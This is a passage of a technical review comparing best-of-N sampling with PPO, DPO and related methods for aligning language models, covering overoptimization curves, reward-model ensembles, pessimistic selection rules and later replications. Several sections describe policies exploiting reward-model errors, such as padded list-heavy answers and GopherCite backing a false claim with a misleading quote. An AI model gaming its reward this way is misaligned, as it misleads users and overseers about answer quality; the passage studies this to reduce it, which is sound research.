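| 0.20 | 2.50 | 6.3 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.15 | 3.33 | 11.1 | 180,000 | 1.67 |

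The best N is sensitive to the quality of the reward model. Reducing b from 0.20 to 0.15 raises the peak score by a third but multiplies the best N by about 130. This makes it hard to predict the best N from experience with another reward model.

Missing the peak matters much less. With b = 0.25, best-of-64 uses fewer than half as many samples as the optimum and still gets 99% of the peak score. Best-of-1,000 gets 95%, and best-of-60,000 gets 66%. The gold score doesn't fall back to the initial policy's level until d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples. If these curves are a fair guide, using somewhat fewer samples than the optimum saves a lot of compute and barely lowers quality.

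These are averages over many prompts, though, so an N that works well overall may be far too large for a prompt where the reward model makes a serious mistake.

### PPO moves further and peaks higher

PPO requires much more KL divergence than best-of-N to raise the gold score or to lower it. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-N's grows only with the logarithm of N. Best-of-N therefore looks far more efficient on a plot of gold score against KL divergence.

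Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimize. Changes unrelated to reward, such as a policy's choice between equally good phrasings, add to the divergence without making the answers better or worse. A well-aimed change can have a large effect while adding little divergence.

Best-of-N and PPO look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, except that PPO starts more slowly and peaks higher. Best-of-N is therefore not inherently safer at equal proxy reward. Its advantage in this experiment came only early in optimization.

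The formulas also describe different declines. Setting the slope of the PPO formula to zero gives

$$d^{*} = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = b\,d^{*}$$

PPO's gold score returns to its starting level at e times the distance at which it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Best-of-N's gold score does so at twice its own peak distance, or four times the divergence.

A larger KL penalty made PPO training settle at a smaller divergence but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. The researchers turned the penalty off in their other experiments and cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

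### Combining several reward models

One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the answers that selection now favors and retrain the reward model, as the summarization project did. For PPO, Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a total training distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k if the coefficients stayed the same. They did not test this prediction.

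Another remedy needs no new human data. If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates will usually look less impressive to the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and tried three ways to combine their scores. The first takes the mean, the second takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

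$$R(x,y) = \text{mean of the scores} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the scores}$$

Two invented answers show how the choice of rule can change the winner, with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in their best-of-N experiments:

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 1.3, 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| B | 3.0, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.30 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

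One model's enthusiasm for B is enough to win on the mean, while the two cautious rules choose A.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold model, trained on human preferences, had 7 billion. They ran best-of-N with N up to 12,500. They also ran a version in which 25% of the training labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among labelers.

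With 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score did not decline at any N tested with either cautious rule, but the mean still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Four or five models gave most of the benefit.

The noisy condition probably had more label noise than OpenAI's data. If two labelers each chose the wrong answer 25% of the time, independently, they would agree on 62.5% of pairs. Agreement was 72% in the summarization project and 73% in WebGPT. The 75% improvement may therefore be larger than OpenAI could have expected in those projects.

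Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data, including the summarization project's comparisons. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point on the summarization comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

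Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, including in their mistakes. An ensemble built from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than one built from a single run:

| Reward model used for best-of-N on Reddit summaries | Win rate against the supervised model |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from five pretraining runs | 90% |

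These results are for 3-billion-parameter reward models with mean scores. The summaries were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes. A separate language model, instructed to compare answers but not trained on those preferences, also rated the ensembles' answers above those from single models.

Taking the lowest score works only if the reward models' scores are comparable. Rewards have no natural zero, so one model might score every answer to a prompt 5 points below the others, and the minimum would then depend on that model alone. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a term to the training loss that kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

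An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. Eisenstein and colleagues found the effects of several such mistakes in policies trained with reinforcement learning. On a helpfulness task, about half of the ensemble-trained policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the preferred answers in the training data. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. All five reward models had learned similar associations and applied them to unfamiliar answers in the same way, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

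Best-of-N showed no such collapse in these experiments, but the researchers used at most 64 samples. That keeps the divergence below 3.2 nats, much less than in their reinforcement learning runs. The results support using ensembles at moderate N but don't show that they would still work at N = 10,000.

### A selection rule that limits each answer's chances

Other researchers have changed the selection rule itself. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, begin by working out how badly best-of-N can do. They assume that every answer has a true numerical reward and write ε² for the reward model's average squared error on the baseline's answers. They also define a coverage number C, which is large when the baseline rarely produces the kind of answer that a good policy would give. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of that good policy by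 at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term is the loss from drawing too few samples to find a good answer. The second is the loss from reward-model errors. This loss grows with N because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it is in a single sample, and the answers whose probability rises most may be those with large errors.

Even when a reward model's average error is small, best-of-N can choose a bad answer if N is large. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the model gives a 1 to a worthless answer that appears once in 1,000 samples on average. If all other scores are correct, the average squared error, ε², is only 0.001. But with N = 1,000, there is a 63% chance that the worthless answer is among the candidates, and no other candidate can outscore it. Huang and colleagues prove that for any large N there are cases in which best-of-N loses about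 as much as the second term allows. This is a worst-case result, so a larger N won't necessarily make answers worse on a particular task.

Even with the best choice of N, which balances the two terms, best-of-N has a loss that shrinks as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. If ε is 0.01 and C is close to 1, these losses are about 0.046 and 0.01. Best-of-N does worse because raising N finds better answers but also weakens the protection against errors.

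Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, separates these jobs. It draws N answers and uses their scores to set a cutoff λ. Each answer then gets a weight:

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

The algorithm chooses the cutoff λ so that the average weight is 1, then picks an answer at random with probability proportional to its weight. For four answers scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5. The answers scoring 0.6 and 0.8 get weights of 1 and 3, so the algorithm returns the best-scoring answer three times as often as the runner-up and never returns the other two. With β = 0.3, the cutoff drops to 0.2, and the probabilities of the top three answers are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, from lowest score to highest. With β = 0.05 or less, the algorithm always returns the top answer, as best-of-N does.

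The upper limit on the weights also limits the damage from a rare error. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, an answer can become at most about 11 times as likely as it was under the baseline. The worthless answer that appears once in 1,000 samples would be returned at most about 1% of the time, however large N became.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on math and science questions with four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. Each cell gives the result for best-of-8,192 first and the pessimistic algorithm second:

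| Reward model | GSM8K (school math) | MMLU (math and chemistry) | MATH (harder math) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2B | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3B | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The reward model mattered far more than the selection rule. With the smallest reward model, choosing from 8,192 answers gave lower accuracy on school math than drawing only one. With the 3-billion-parameter reward model, the two selection rules were practically tied on all three tests.

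The comparison also favors the pessimistic algorithm, because the researchers used its best β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Many of the differences are not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because best-of-N with a well-chosen N is, according to their theory, nearly optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

### A better verdict when the goal is win rate

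Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average reward is often the wrong goal, because nobody observes a true numerical reward when people only compare answers. They instead study the win rate, which is how often a judge would prefer the returned answer to one from the baseline. WebGPT's 68% for best-of-64 is a win rate.

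They also measure the reward model differently. Squared error depends on the scale of the scores, which best-of-N ignores, so Sriraman and Block instead use the pairwise error, the share of random pairs of baseline answers that the reward model puts in the wrong order, with ties counting as half an error when only one side sees a tie. Writing δ for this error and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall in win rate is at most

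$$N\delta + \mathcal{E}_N$$

The second term measures how much of the good policy's probability lies on answers that N samples from the baseline are unlikely to include. It shrinks as N grows, while the first term grows, so the trade-off is the same as before. But Sriraman and Block prove that, with a well-chosen N, no other method using the same samples and scores can guarantee a smaller shortfall than best-of-N, up to a logarithmic factor.

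Huang and colleagues measure losses in average reward, while Sriraman and Block measure them in win rate, so their results don't contradict each other. Huang and colleagues prove their limits with rare answers whose true rewards differ greatly from their scores. Such answers can dominate an average but have little effect on a win rate, which doesn't depend on the margin of each win. An answer better than 99% of the baseline's already wins 99% of the time, so replacing it with one a hundred times as valuable adds at most 1 percentage point. Sriraman and Block also show that, when win rate is the goal, the pessimistic algorithm can do worse than a simpler cautious rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best β.

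Too large an N still makes answers worse. In the earlier example, where the reward model added 10 points to one answer in 1,000, the pairwise error is 0.001. The win rate peaks at about 96% near N = 45 and falls to about 74% at N = 1,000. Average quality peaks at a larger N, around 128, so even with the same reward model, the best N depends on whether the goal is win rate or average quality.

The guarantee is too weak to use for choosing N in practice. If a reward model misordered 5% of pairs, Nδ would reach 1 at N = 20, and the guarantee would rule out nothing. Real reward models may well have error rates that high, yet best-of-64 worked in WebGPT, presumably because their mistakes are less concentrated on the highest-scoring answers than in the worst case.

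To raise N without this risk, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top 1/M of the samples. With N = 1,024 and M = 16, the system would return one of the 64 highest-scoring answers. No answer can then become more than about 16 times as likely as it was before selection, and drawing more samples only makes the cutoff more precise. The reward model would score the chosen answer above a random one about 97% of the time, compared with 94% for best-of-16.

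That is a small gain for 64 times as many samples. M also still needs tuning, as N does in best-of-N. Sriraman and Block give proofs but no experiments, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the main method wherever users don't need performance to hold steady as N grows.

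## Later comparisons of best-of-N with reinforcement learning

In WebGPT, best-of-64 sampling from the supervised baseline beat a single answer from the PPO policy, and PPO stopped helping once both policies drew the same number of answers. Later studies reproduced the first result for questions answered with quoted evidence, but not for general instructions. The evidence is mixed on the second result, which compares the methods at equal inference compute.

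### Questions answered with quoted evidence

The closest replication is DeepMind's GopherCite. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, to answer a question and support the answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search unchanged and reads the pages that come back, rather than browsing. For best-of-N, it generates each candidate from one page, taking the top pages in turn, so the candidates draw on different sources.

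A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 33,242 human comparisons, then picks the answer. Its only inputs are the question, the answer and the quote. It is a fortieth of the policy's size, so scoring a sample adds little to the compute needed to generate it.

Menick and colleagues trained their supervised model on Gopher's own answers, filtered by human raters, rather than on human demonstrations as in WebGPT. For reinforcement learning, they used advantage actor-critic (A2C) with a KL penalty. A2C is similar to PPO but doesn't limit the size of each update.

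Paid contractors judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. The test sets were 115 factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and 121 questions from ELI5, the forum that supplied most of WebGPT's questions. The table gives the share of answers that passed both tests:

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
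| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-N | 74.8% (N = 64) | 66.9% (N = 16) |

Best-of-64 sampling from the supervised model beat a single answer from the trained policy by 19 points on Natural Questions and 12 on ELI5. If we treat the ratings as independent, each gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the lead on Natural Questions is clear and the one on ELI5 is less certain. As in WebGPT, best-of-64 used 64 times as many samples.

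With equal numbers of samples, the results differ between the two test sets. On Natural Questions, the supervised model led by 5 points at N = 64, less than one standard error. On ELI5, the reinforcement learning policy led at every N tested, and its best-of-16 answers beat the supervised model's best-of-64 answers by 9 points. Menick and colleagues say their results agree with WebGPT that the supervised model does better under selection, but this is true only for Natural Questions. The ELI5 result also has weaknesses, because the researchers chose N = 16 for working best in their tests, and the two policies practically tied, at 42.9% and 41.7%, when raters compared best-of-64 answers with top Reddit answers.

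The researchers offered two hypotheses for the result on Natural Questions but tested neither. Reinforcement learning may have made the answers less varied, as Nakano and colleagues suggested for WebGPT. Reinforcement learning also used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions in training, which may have tuned the policy toward them. The second hypothesis would explain why the policy kept its advantage on ELI5.

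Another of their experiments bears on the idea that WebGPT's selection worked partly by picking answers that happened to find a good source. When the supervised model could use only Wikipedia pages, best-of-64 raised its score on Natural Questions from 58.3% to 74.8%. With pages from the whole web, a single answer did worse and the selected answer did better, so the gain grew from 16.5 points to 29.6. This would be expected if a wider range of pages makes any one sample less reliable but makes it more likely that at least one of the 64 finds a good source. The difference between the gains is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it is weak evidence at most.

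Because GopherCite kept using its reward model after training, it could also decline questions by answering "I don't know" whenever its best candidate answer scored below a threshold. When the threshold was set so that it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 passed both tests.

But selection improved only what the reward model measured. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of the supervised model's best-of-16 answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and supported this false answer by quoting a page about the company's slogan.

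### Conversation and general instructions

Anthropic tested best-of-N on open-ended conversation with a 52-billion-parameter model and a reward model of the same size, trained only on judgments of helpfulness. Crowdworkers talked with two systems at once and chose the better reply at each turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that increasing the number of samples from 1 to 4, 16 and then 64 clearly helped at each step. It also reports that Anthropic's final PPO models, which generated only one reply per turn, seemed to do about as well as best-of-64 or better.

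This is weak evidence, and the paper says the comparison was made "very roughly and heuristically". The best-of-N test came from an earlier stage of the project, with different data and settings. PPO probably also had the better reward model. By the end, the training data included 52,000 helpfulness comparisons collected with best-of-N models, usually at N = 16, and 22,000 collected with PPO models that Anthropic updated about once a week. The reward model had therefore been trained on many PPO answers, unlike WebGPT's reward model.

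Best-of-N sampling requires extra computation at inference, and the system can't show a reply word by word because it must score all the candidates before choosing one. Crowdworkers in the experiment reported that these conversations were slower, and Anthropic raised their pay.

*AlpacaFarm* provides a better-controlled comparison. It fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, on 10,000 examples, then collected human choices between pairs of the model's answers to another 10,000 instructions. It trained a reward model on these choices and used that reward model for both PPO and best-of-N. Crowdworkers compared each system's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. PPO, which generated only one answer per instruction, won 55.1% of these comparisons, best-of-N won 50.7%, and the supervised model won 44.3%.

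On the reward scale, PPO gained 0.43 over the supervised model and best-of-N gained 0.26, the reverse of their order in WebGPT. The difference between them is about 1.8 standard errors, so PPO's advantage is likely but not certain. Best-of-N also used far more inference compute. The main results give N as 1,024, but another table reports 51% for best-of-16, which may be the same result under a different label. Even if N was 16, best-of-N used 16 times as many samples as PPO.

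Some of PPO's lead may come from its longer answers. Answers averaged 278 characters for the supervised model, 570 for best-of-16, and about 637 for PPO. Crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers, and the reported win rates don't correct for this.

The same project also shows that the choice of judge can greatly affect the comparison. To save money, the researchers used language models to simulate a pool of 13 annotators, and they randomly flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate human inconsistency. With these annotators, PPO and best-of-1024 were nearly tied, with win rates of 46.8% and 45.0%. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied all the labels and also judged the answers, best-of-1024 did much better than PPO.

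That GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but it was much more consistent. One of its judgments differed from the majority of three others about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. Pushing PPO or best-of-N too far lowered the win rate with human labels but not with GPT-4 labels. The researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels produce a worse reward model, which selection from 1,024 answers then exploits. Because they changed the training labels and the judge together, the experiment doesn't show which change put best-of-N ahead.

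### Reddit summaries and direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, returned to OpenAI's summarization task and its human comparisons. Their method, DPO, trains a policy on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model and without generating answers during training. It starts from the same KL-penalized goal as PPO, which has an exact solution:

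$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Computing it would require adding up over every possible answer, so nobody can sample from this policy directly. But we can turn the equation around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

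Only differences in reward matter to the Bradley–Terry model, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

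Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred summary and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 0.5, the value used for summarization, the implied difference in reward is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69. The implied probability that people will choose the preferred summary is therefore two thirds, and the loss is 0.41.

Rafailov and colleagues started their policies from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with those the posters had written. DPO won 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each with one summary at a temperature of 0. Best-of-N, with up to 128 samples, had a lower maximum win rate than DPO, but the paper plots its results without printing the percentages and doesn't compare it with PPO in the text. A single DPO summary therefore did better than the best of many samples, but the study doesn't settle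 whether PPO and best-of-N perform equally well, as OpenAI had found.

"Direct Preference Optimization" (DPO) used dialogue as its second task, with Anthropic's comparisons and Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model. DPO did as well as best-of-128 or better, although best-of-128 drew 128 samples per prompt and DPO drew one. Best-of-N's win rate leveled off at roughly 64 to 128 samples.

The dialogue experiment does not include a fair comparison with PPO. The researchers tried a published PPO model for the same dialogue data but could find no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. They then treated best-of-128 as "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance", partly because both methods optimize the same reward. Because this assumes that best-of-128 and PPO perform about equally, the dialogue results are not evidence that they do.

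### How much room selection leaves for training

The exact solution π* above also limits what any training method can achieve, because a policy with the same KL divergence and a higher average reward would do better on the objective that π* maximizes. To compare best-of-N with this limit, we again assume that rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying that distribution by e^(r/β) raises its mean by 1/β and produces a divergence of 1/(2β²), so the largest possible gain at a given divergence is √(2 KL).

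| N | KL, in nats | Gain from best-of-N | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Best-of-N gets more than 90% of the possible gain in each row. Reinforcement learning can't do much better while staying equally close to the baseline, but it can move further away. At 12 nats, about where WebGPT stopped PPO, the largest possible gain is 4.9 standard deviations. The Anthropic researchers found the same general pattern in practice, with reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence through much of PPO training.

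A PPO policy that needs a larger divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward, as in the 2020 summarization project, must be well short of the ideal policy for its own objective. Rafailov and colleagues found direct evidence of such a shortfall when they trained policies to continue film reviews in a positive tone. DPO reached a higher true reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Neither this result nor the ceiling on reward at a given divergence shows how people would rate the answers when the reward model is wrong.

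### Comparisons since 2025

Recent work more often treats selection and training as methods to combine. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues say best-of-N can be added to almost any policy, including one already trained with PPO or DPO. They don't report win rates for best-of-N against a policy trained on the same reward model.

The survey also describes a change in what theorists compare. Aminian and colleagues (2026) bound how far best-of-N falls short of the ideal KL-penalized policy, in terms of the number of samples, the baseline and the accuracy of the reward model. The bound helps explain when selection is efficient, but it can't predict which method people would prefer, because a real PPO run may be far from that ideal.

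Many math and programming projects now train against automatic checks of correctness instead of learned preferences. Liu and colleagues point out that the main difficulty then shifts from noisy human judgments to finding enough correct answers to learn from. If reinforcement learning beat best-of-N on such tasks, that would therefore be weak evidence about WebGPT's setting. Bhatnagar's image-generation study is also inconclusive, because its result depended heavily on the selector's quality.

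Lambert's course on post-training gives some idea of current practice. In *Lecture 2*, he presents rejection sampling as a simple way to choose better training data, a step that reinforcement learning later replaces. That order may reflect the compute needed to draw many answers for every user as much as any difference in quality.

The human-judged win rates from GopherCite and *AlpacaFarm* date from 2022 and 2023. Current policies start from much stronger models and are trained differently, so whether those win rates apply to them is conjecture.

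### Conditions that go with a win for selection

In the table, the trained policy generates one answer, so best-of-N sampling always uses more inference compute. The percentages are comparable only within a row because the studies measured different things.

| Study and task | Judge | Reward-model data | Selection | Trained policy | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Labelers | Includes PPO and best-of-N summaries | No figures given | PPO, no figures given | Neither, at equal reward |
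| Nakano and colleagues, questions with browsing | Contractors | Mostly baseline and best-of-N answers | 68% (N = 64) | PPO 58% | Selection |
| Menick and colleagues, Natural Questions | Contractors | Answers from successive models | 80.0% (N = 64) | A2C 60.9% | Selection |
| Menick and colleagues, ELI5 | Contractors | Answers from successive models | 57.9% (N = 64) | A2C 46.3% | Selection, less certainly |
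| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, conversation | Crowdworkers | Different data for each method | Plotted (N = 64) | PPO, no matched figure | Neither or PPO, very roughly |
| *AlpacaFarm*, instructions | Crowdworkers | Baseline answers only | 50.7% (N = 1,024 or 16) | PPO 55.1% | PPO, probably |
| *AlpacaFarm*, instructions | 13 simulated annotators | Baseline answers only | 45.0% (N = 1,024) | PPO 46.8% | Neither |
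| *AlpacaFarm*, instructions | One GPT-4 prompt | Baseline answers only | Plotted (N = 1,024) | PPO, plotted | Selection |
| Rafailov and colleagues, Reddit summaries | GPT-4 | OpenAI's comparisons | Plotted (N up to 128) | DPO 61%, PPO 57% | DPO |
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | GPT-4 | Anthropic's comparisons | Plotted (N = 128) | DPO, plotted | Neither or DPO |

Weak tuning of PPO could explain the pattern, but this is unproven. The WebGPT team could run only a few trials at the largest model size, and PPO lost to best-of-N. PPO won in *AlpacaFarm*, where the researchers tuned it in cheap simulations before training on human data. The sampling temperature can also decide a comparison. In the DPO study, people preferred a PPO policy's summaries at temperature 1 over its summaries at temperature 0 only 17% of the time. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by varying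 PPO's tuning against a fixed best-of-N system.

A small N doesn't explain why best-of-N beat reinforcement learning in some studies but not others. Best-of-N won with 64 samples in WebGPT and GopherCite, but Anthropic's PPO models seemed to do at least as well as best-of-N with the same number of samples. Best-of-N also lost to PPO in *AlpacaFarm*, where it is unclear whether N was 16 or 1,024. The best N depends on the reward model, so there is no single N at which best-of-N starts to beat reinforcement learning.

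The source of the reward model's data matters, but PPO can succeed even when the reward model was not trained on PPO's answers, contrary to what WebGPT's result suggests. In *AlpacaFarm*, PPO beat best-of-N although every training comparison involved answers from the supervised model. The source of the labels had a larger effect there. Human judges gave PPO a win rate of 55% when it trained on human labels, 50% with labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 43% with labels from the simulated pool. This 12-point range is nearly three times PPO's lead over best-of-N.

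Changing the judge can also change which method wins. GPT-4 preferred DPO summaries to PPO summaries 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under one that also asked for conciseness, while human judges preferred them 58% of the time. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 favored longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. A lead of a few points under one automated judge is therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

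In human evaluations, best-of-N's clear wins came from WebGPT and GopherCite, where different samples could rely on different web pages. PPO did at least as well on conversation and general instructions, where all candidates had the same information. This suggests that best-of-N is most useful when it can choose among sources as well as wordings, but the studies also differ in their models, training algorithms and reward data. A direct test would give every candidate the same pages and measure how much of best-of-N's lead remained.

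## Cheaper selection and training on the selected answers

Best-of-N takes about N times as much compute for every answer the system gives. It also needs more hardware to avoid making users wait longer. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) could generate 120 answers at once on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, so best-of-3,840 would have needed 32 GPUs to finish in the same time. Researchers have tried to reduce the compute by dropping weak candidates early and by training the model to produce, on its first attempt, the kind of answer best-of-N would select. Others keep the N samples and train the model to make better use of them.

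### Dropping weak candidates early

The beginning of an answer is often a good predictor of its final score. Sun and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking how to hack into a bank account. An answer that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 when complete. Another, which started to explain what hackers do, scored −1.88 partway through and −0.50 when complete. Best-of-N would spend compute finishing both.

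Their method, speculative rejection, works as follows:

1. The system starts far more answers than the GPU's memory could hold if they were all finished.
2. It generates all of them in parallel until the memory is nearly full.
3. The reward model scores the partial answers, and the system drops a fixed share of the lowest-scoring ones, such as half.
4. The remaining answers continue until the memory fills up again, and the system repeats the scoring.
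5. When no unfinished answers remain, the system returns the finished answer with the highest score.

This works because short texts take up little memory, so ordinary best-of-N leaves most of the GPU's memory empty at the start. Suppose a GPU can hold 120 complete answers of equal length. It can also hold the first 1/32 of each of 3,840 answers. Dropping half of them makes room for the other 1,920 to double in length, and after five such rounds 120 complete answers remain. The system has written as much text as 420 complete answers, about a ninth of what best-of-3,840 requires.

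Sun and colleagues tested the method on instructions from *AlpacaFarm*. With Llama-3-8B as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, one GPU reached a reward that best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match in a similar time. They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers with those from best-of-120, using a different reward model for selection:

| Policy | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative rejection, dropping half each round |
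|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

These win rates are noisy because the experiments used 100 prompts, which would give each figure a standard error of about 4 to 5 points. The paper has no error bars. It is also unclear why a shortcut would beat the full method by 14 points with Llama-3-8B. The method helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct less, partly because its shorter answers leave time for fewer rounds of rejection.

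Partial scores can mislead because reward models are trained on complete answers. Selection may drop an answer that starts with background and makes its best point at the end, and keep one that opens confidently but reaches a wrong conclusion. For one prompt, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers and scored each after 256 tokens. The ideal cutoff would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without dropping the answer with the highest final score, but finding that cutoff requires knowing in advance which answer that is. Dropping fewer answers per round is safer but slower. Sun and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict the final score from a partial answer.

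Early stopping would probably have helped little in OpenAI's two projects. Reddit summaries are too short for it to save much, and WebGPT's reward model can't score a session while the model is still browsing.

### Fine-tuning on the winners

Training can remove the need for extra samples and a reward model at inference. The simplest way is to draw N answers to each training prompt, keep the one that the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the language model on it as if a person had written it. Meta used this method in 2023 for Llama 2.

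Training on the selected answers would reproduce best-of-N exactly with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but it may fall well short with realistic amounts of data. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) reports that fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on best-of-8 winners gave "only marginal improvement" over the original model, probably because the winner's text doesn't show what was wrong with the seven losers. The Llama 2 models were larger and went through several rounds of fine-tuning, so they may have gained more.

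### The distribution to imitate

Other methods start from the exact probability that best-of-N returns each answer. Let P≤(y) be the chance that a random baseline answer scores no higher than y, and P<(y) the chance that it scores lower. If no two different answers have the same score, then

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y) = P_{\le}(y)^N - P_{<}(y)^N$$

The first term is the chance that none of the N draws beats y. Subtracting the chance that all of them are worse than y leaves the cases where y itself wins. Here is an example with three possible answers and N = 4:

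| Answer | Baseline probability | P< | P≤ | Best-of-4 probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Middle | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 35% |
| Best | 20% | 0.8 | 1 | 59% |

Like best-of-N, the formula depends only on the order of the rewards. To train a model to match this distribution, we only need to know an answer's rank among the baseline's answers. We can estimate that rank by drawing some baseline answers and counting how many score lower.

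Gui and colleagues also give a reason to imitate best-of-N in particular. They show that its win rate is less than 1 percentage point below the highest that any policy with the same KL divergence can achieve, where a win means getting a higher reward.

The same ranking can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, show that, apart from a correction for drawing the same answer twice, the best-of-N distribution is the policy that maximizes

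$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_{\le}(y)\big] - \frac{1}{N-1}\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}})$$

This is the usual KL-penalized objective, with the logarithm of the answer's percentile as the reward and β equal to 1/(N−1), or about 0.016 for N = 64. An answer at the 10th percentile gets a reward of −2.30, one at the median −0.69 and one at the 99th percentile −0.01. Avoiding bad answers therefore raises the reward much more than turning good answers into excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it harder for the policy to exploit the reward model. But the objective still gives a bad answer the highest reward if the reward model ranks it first.

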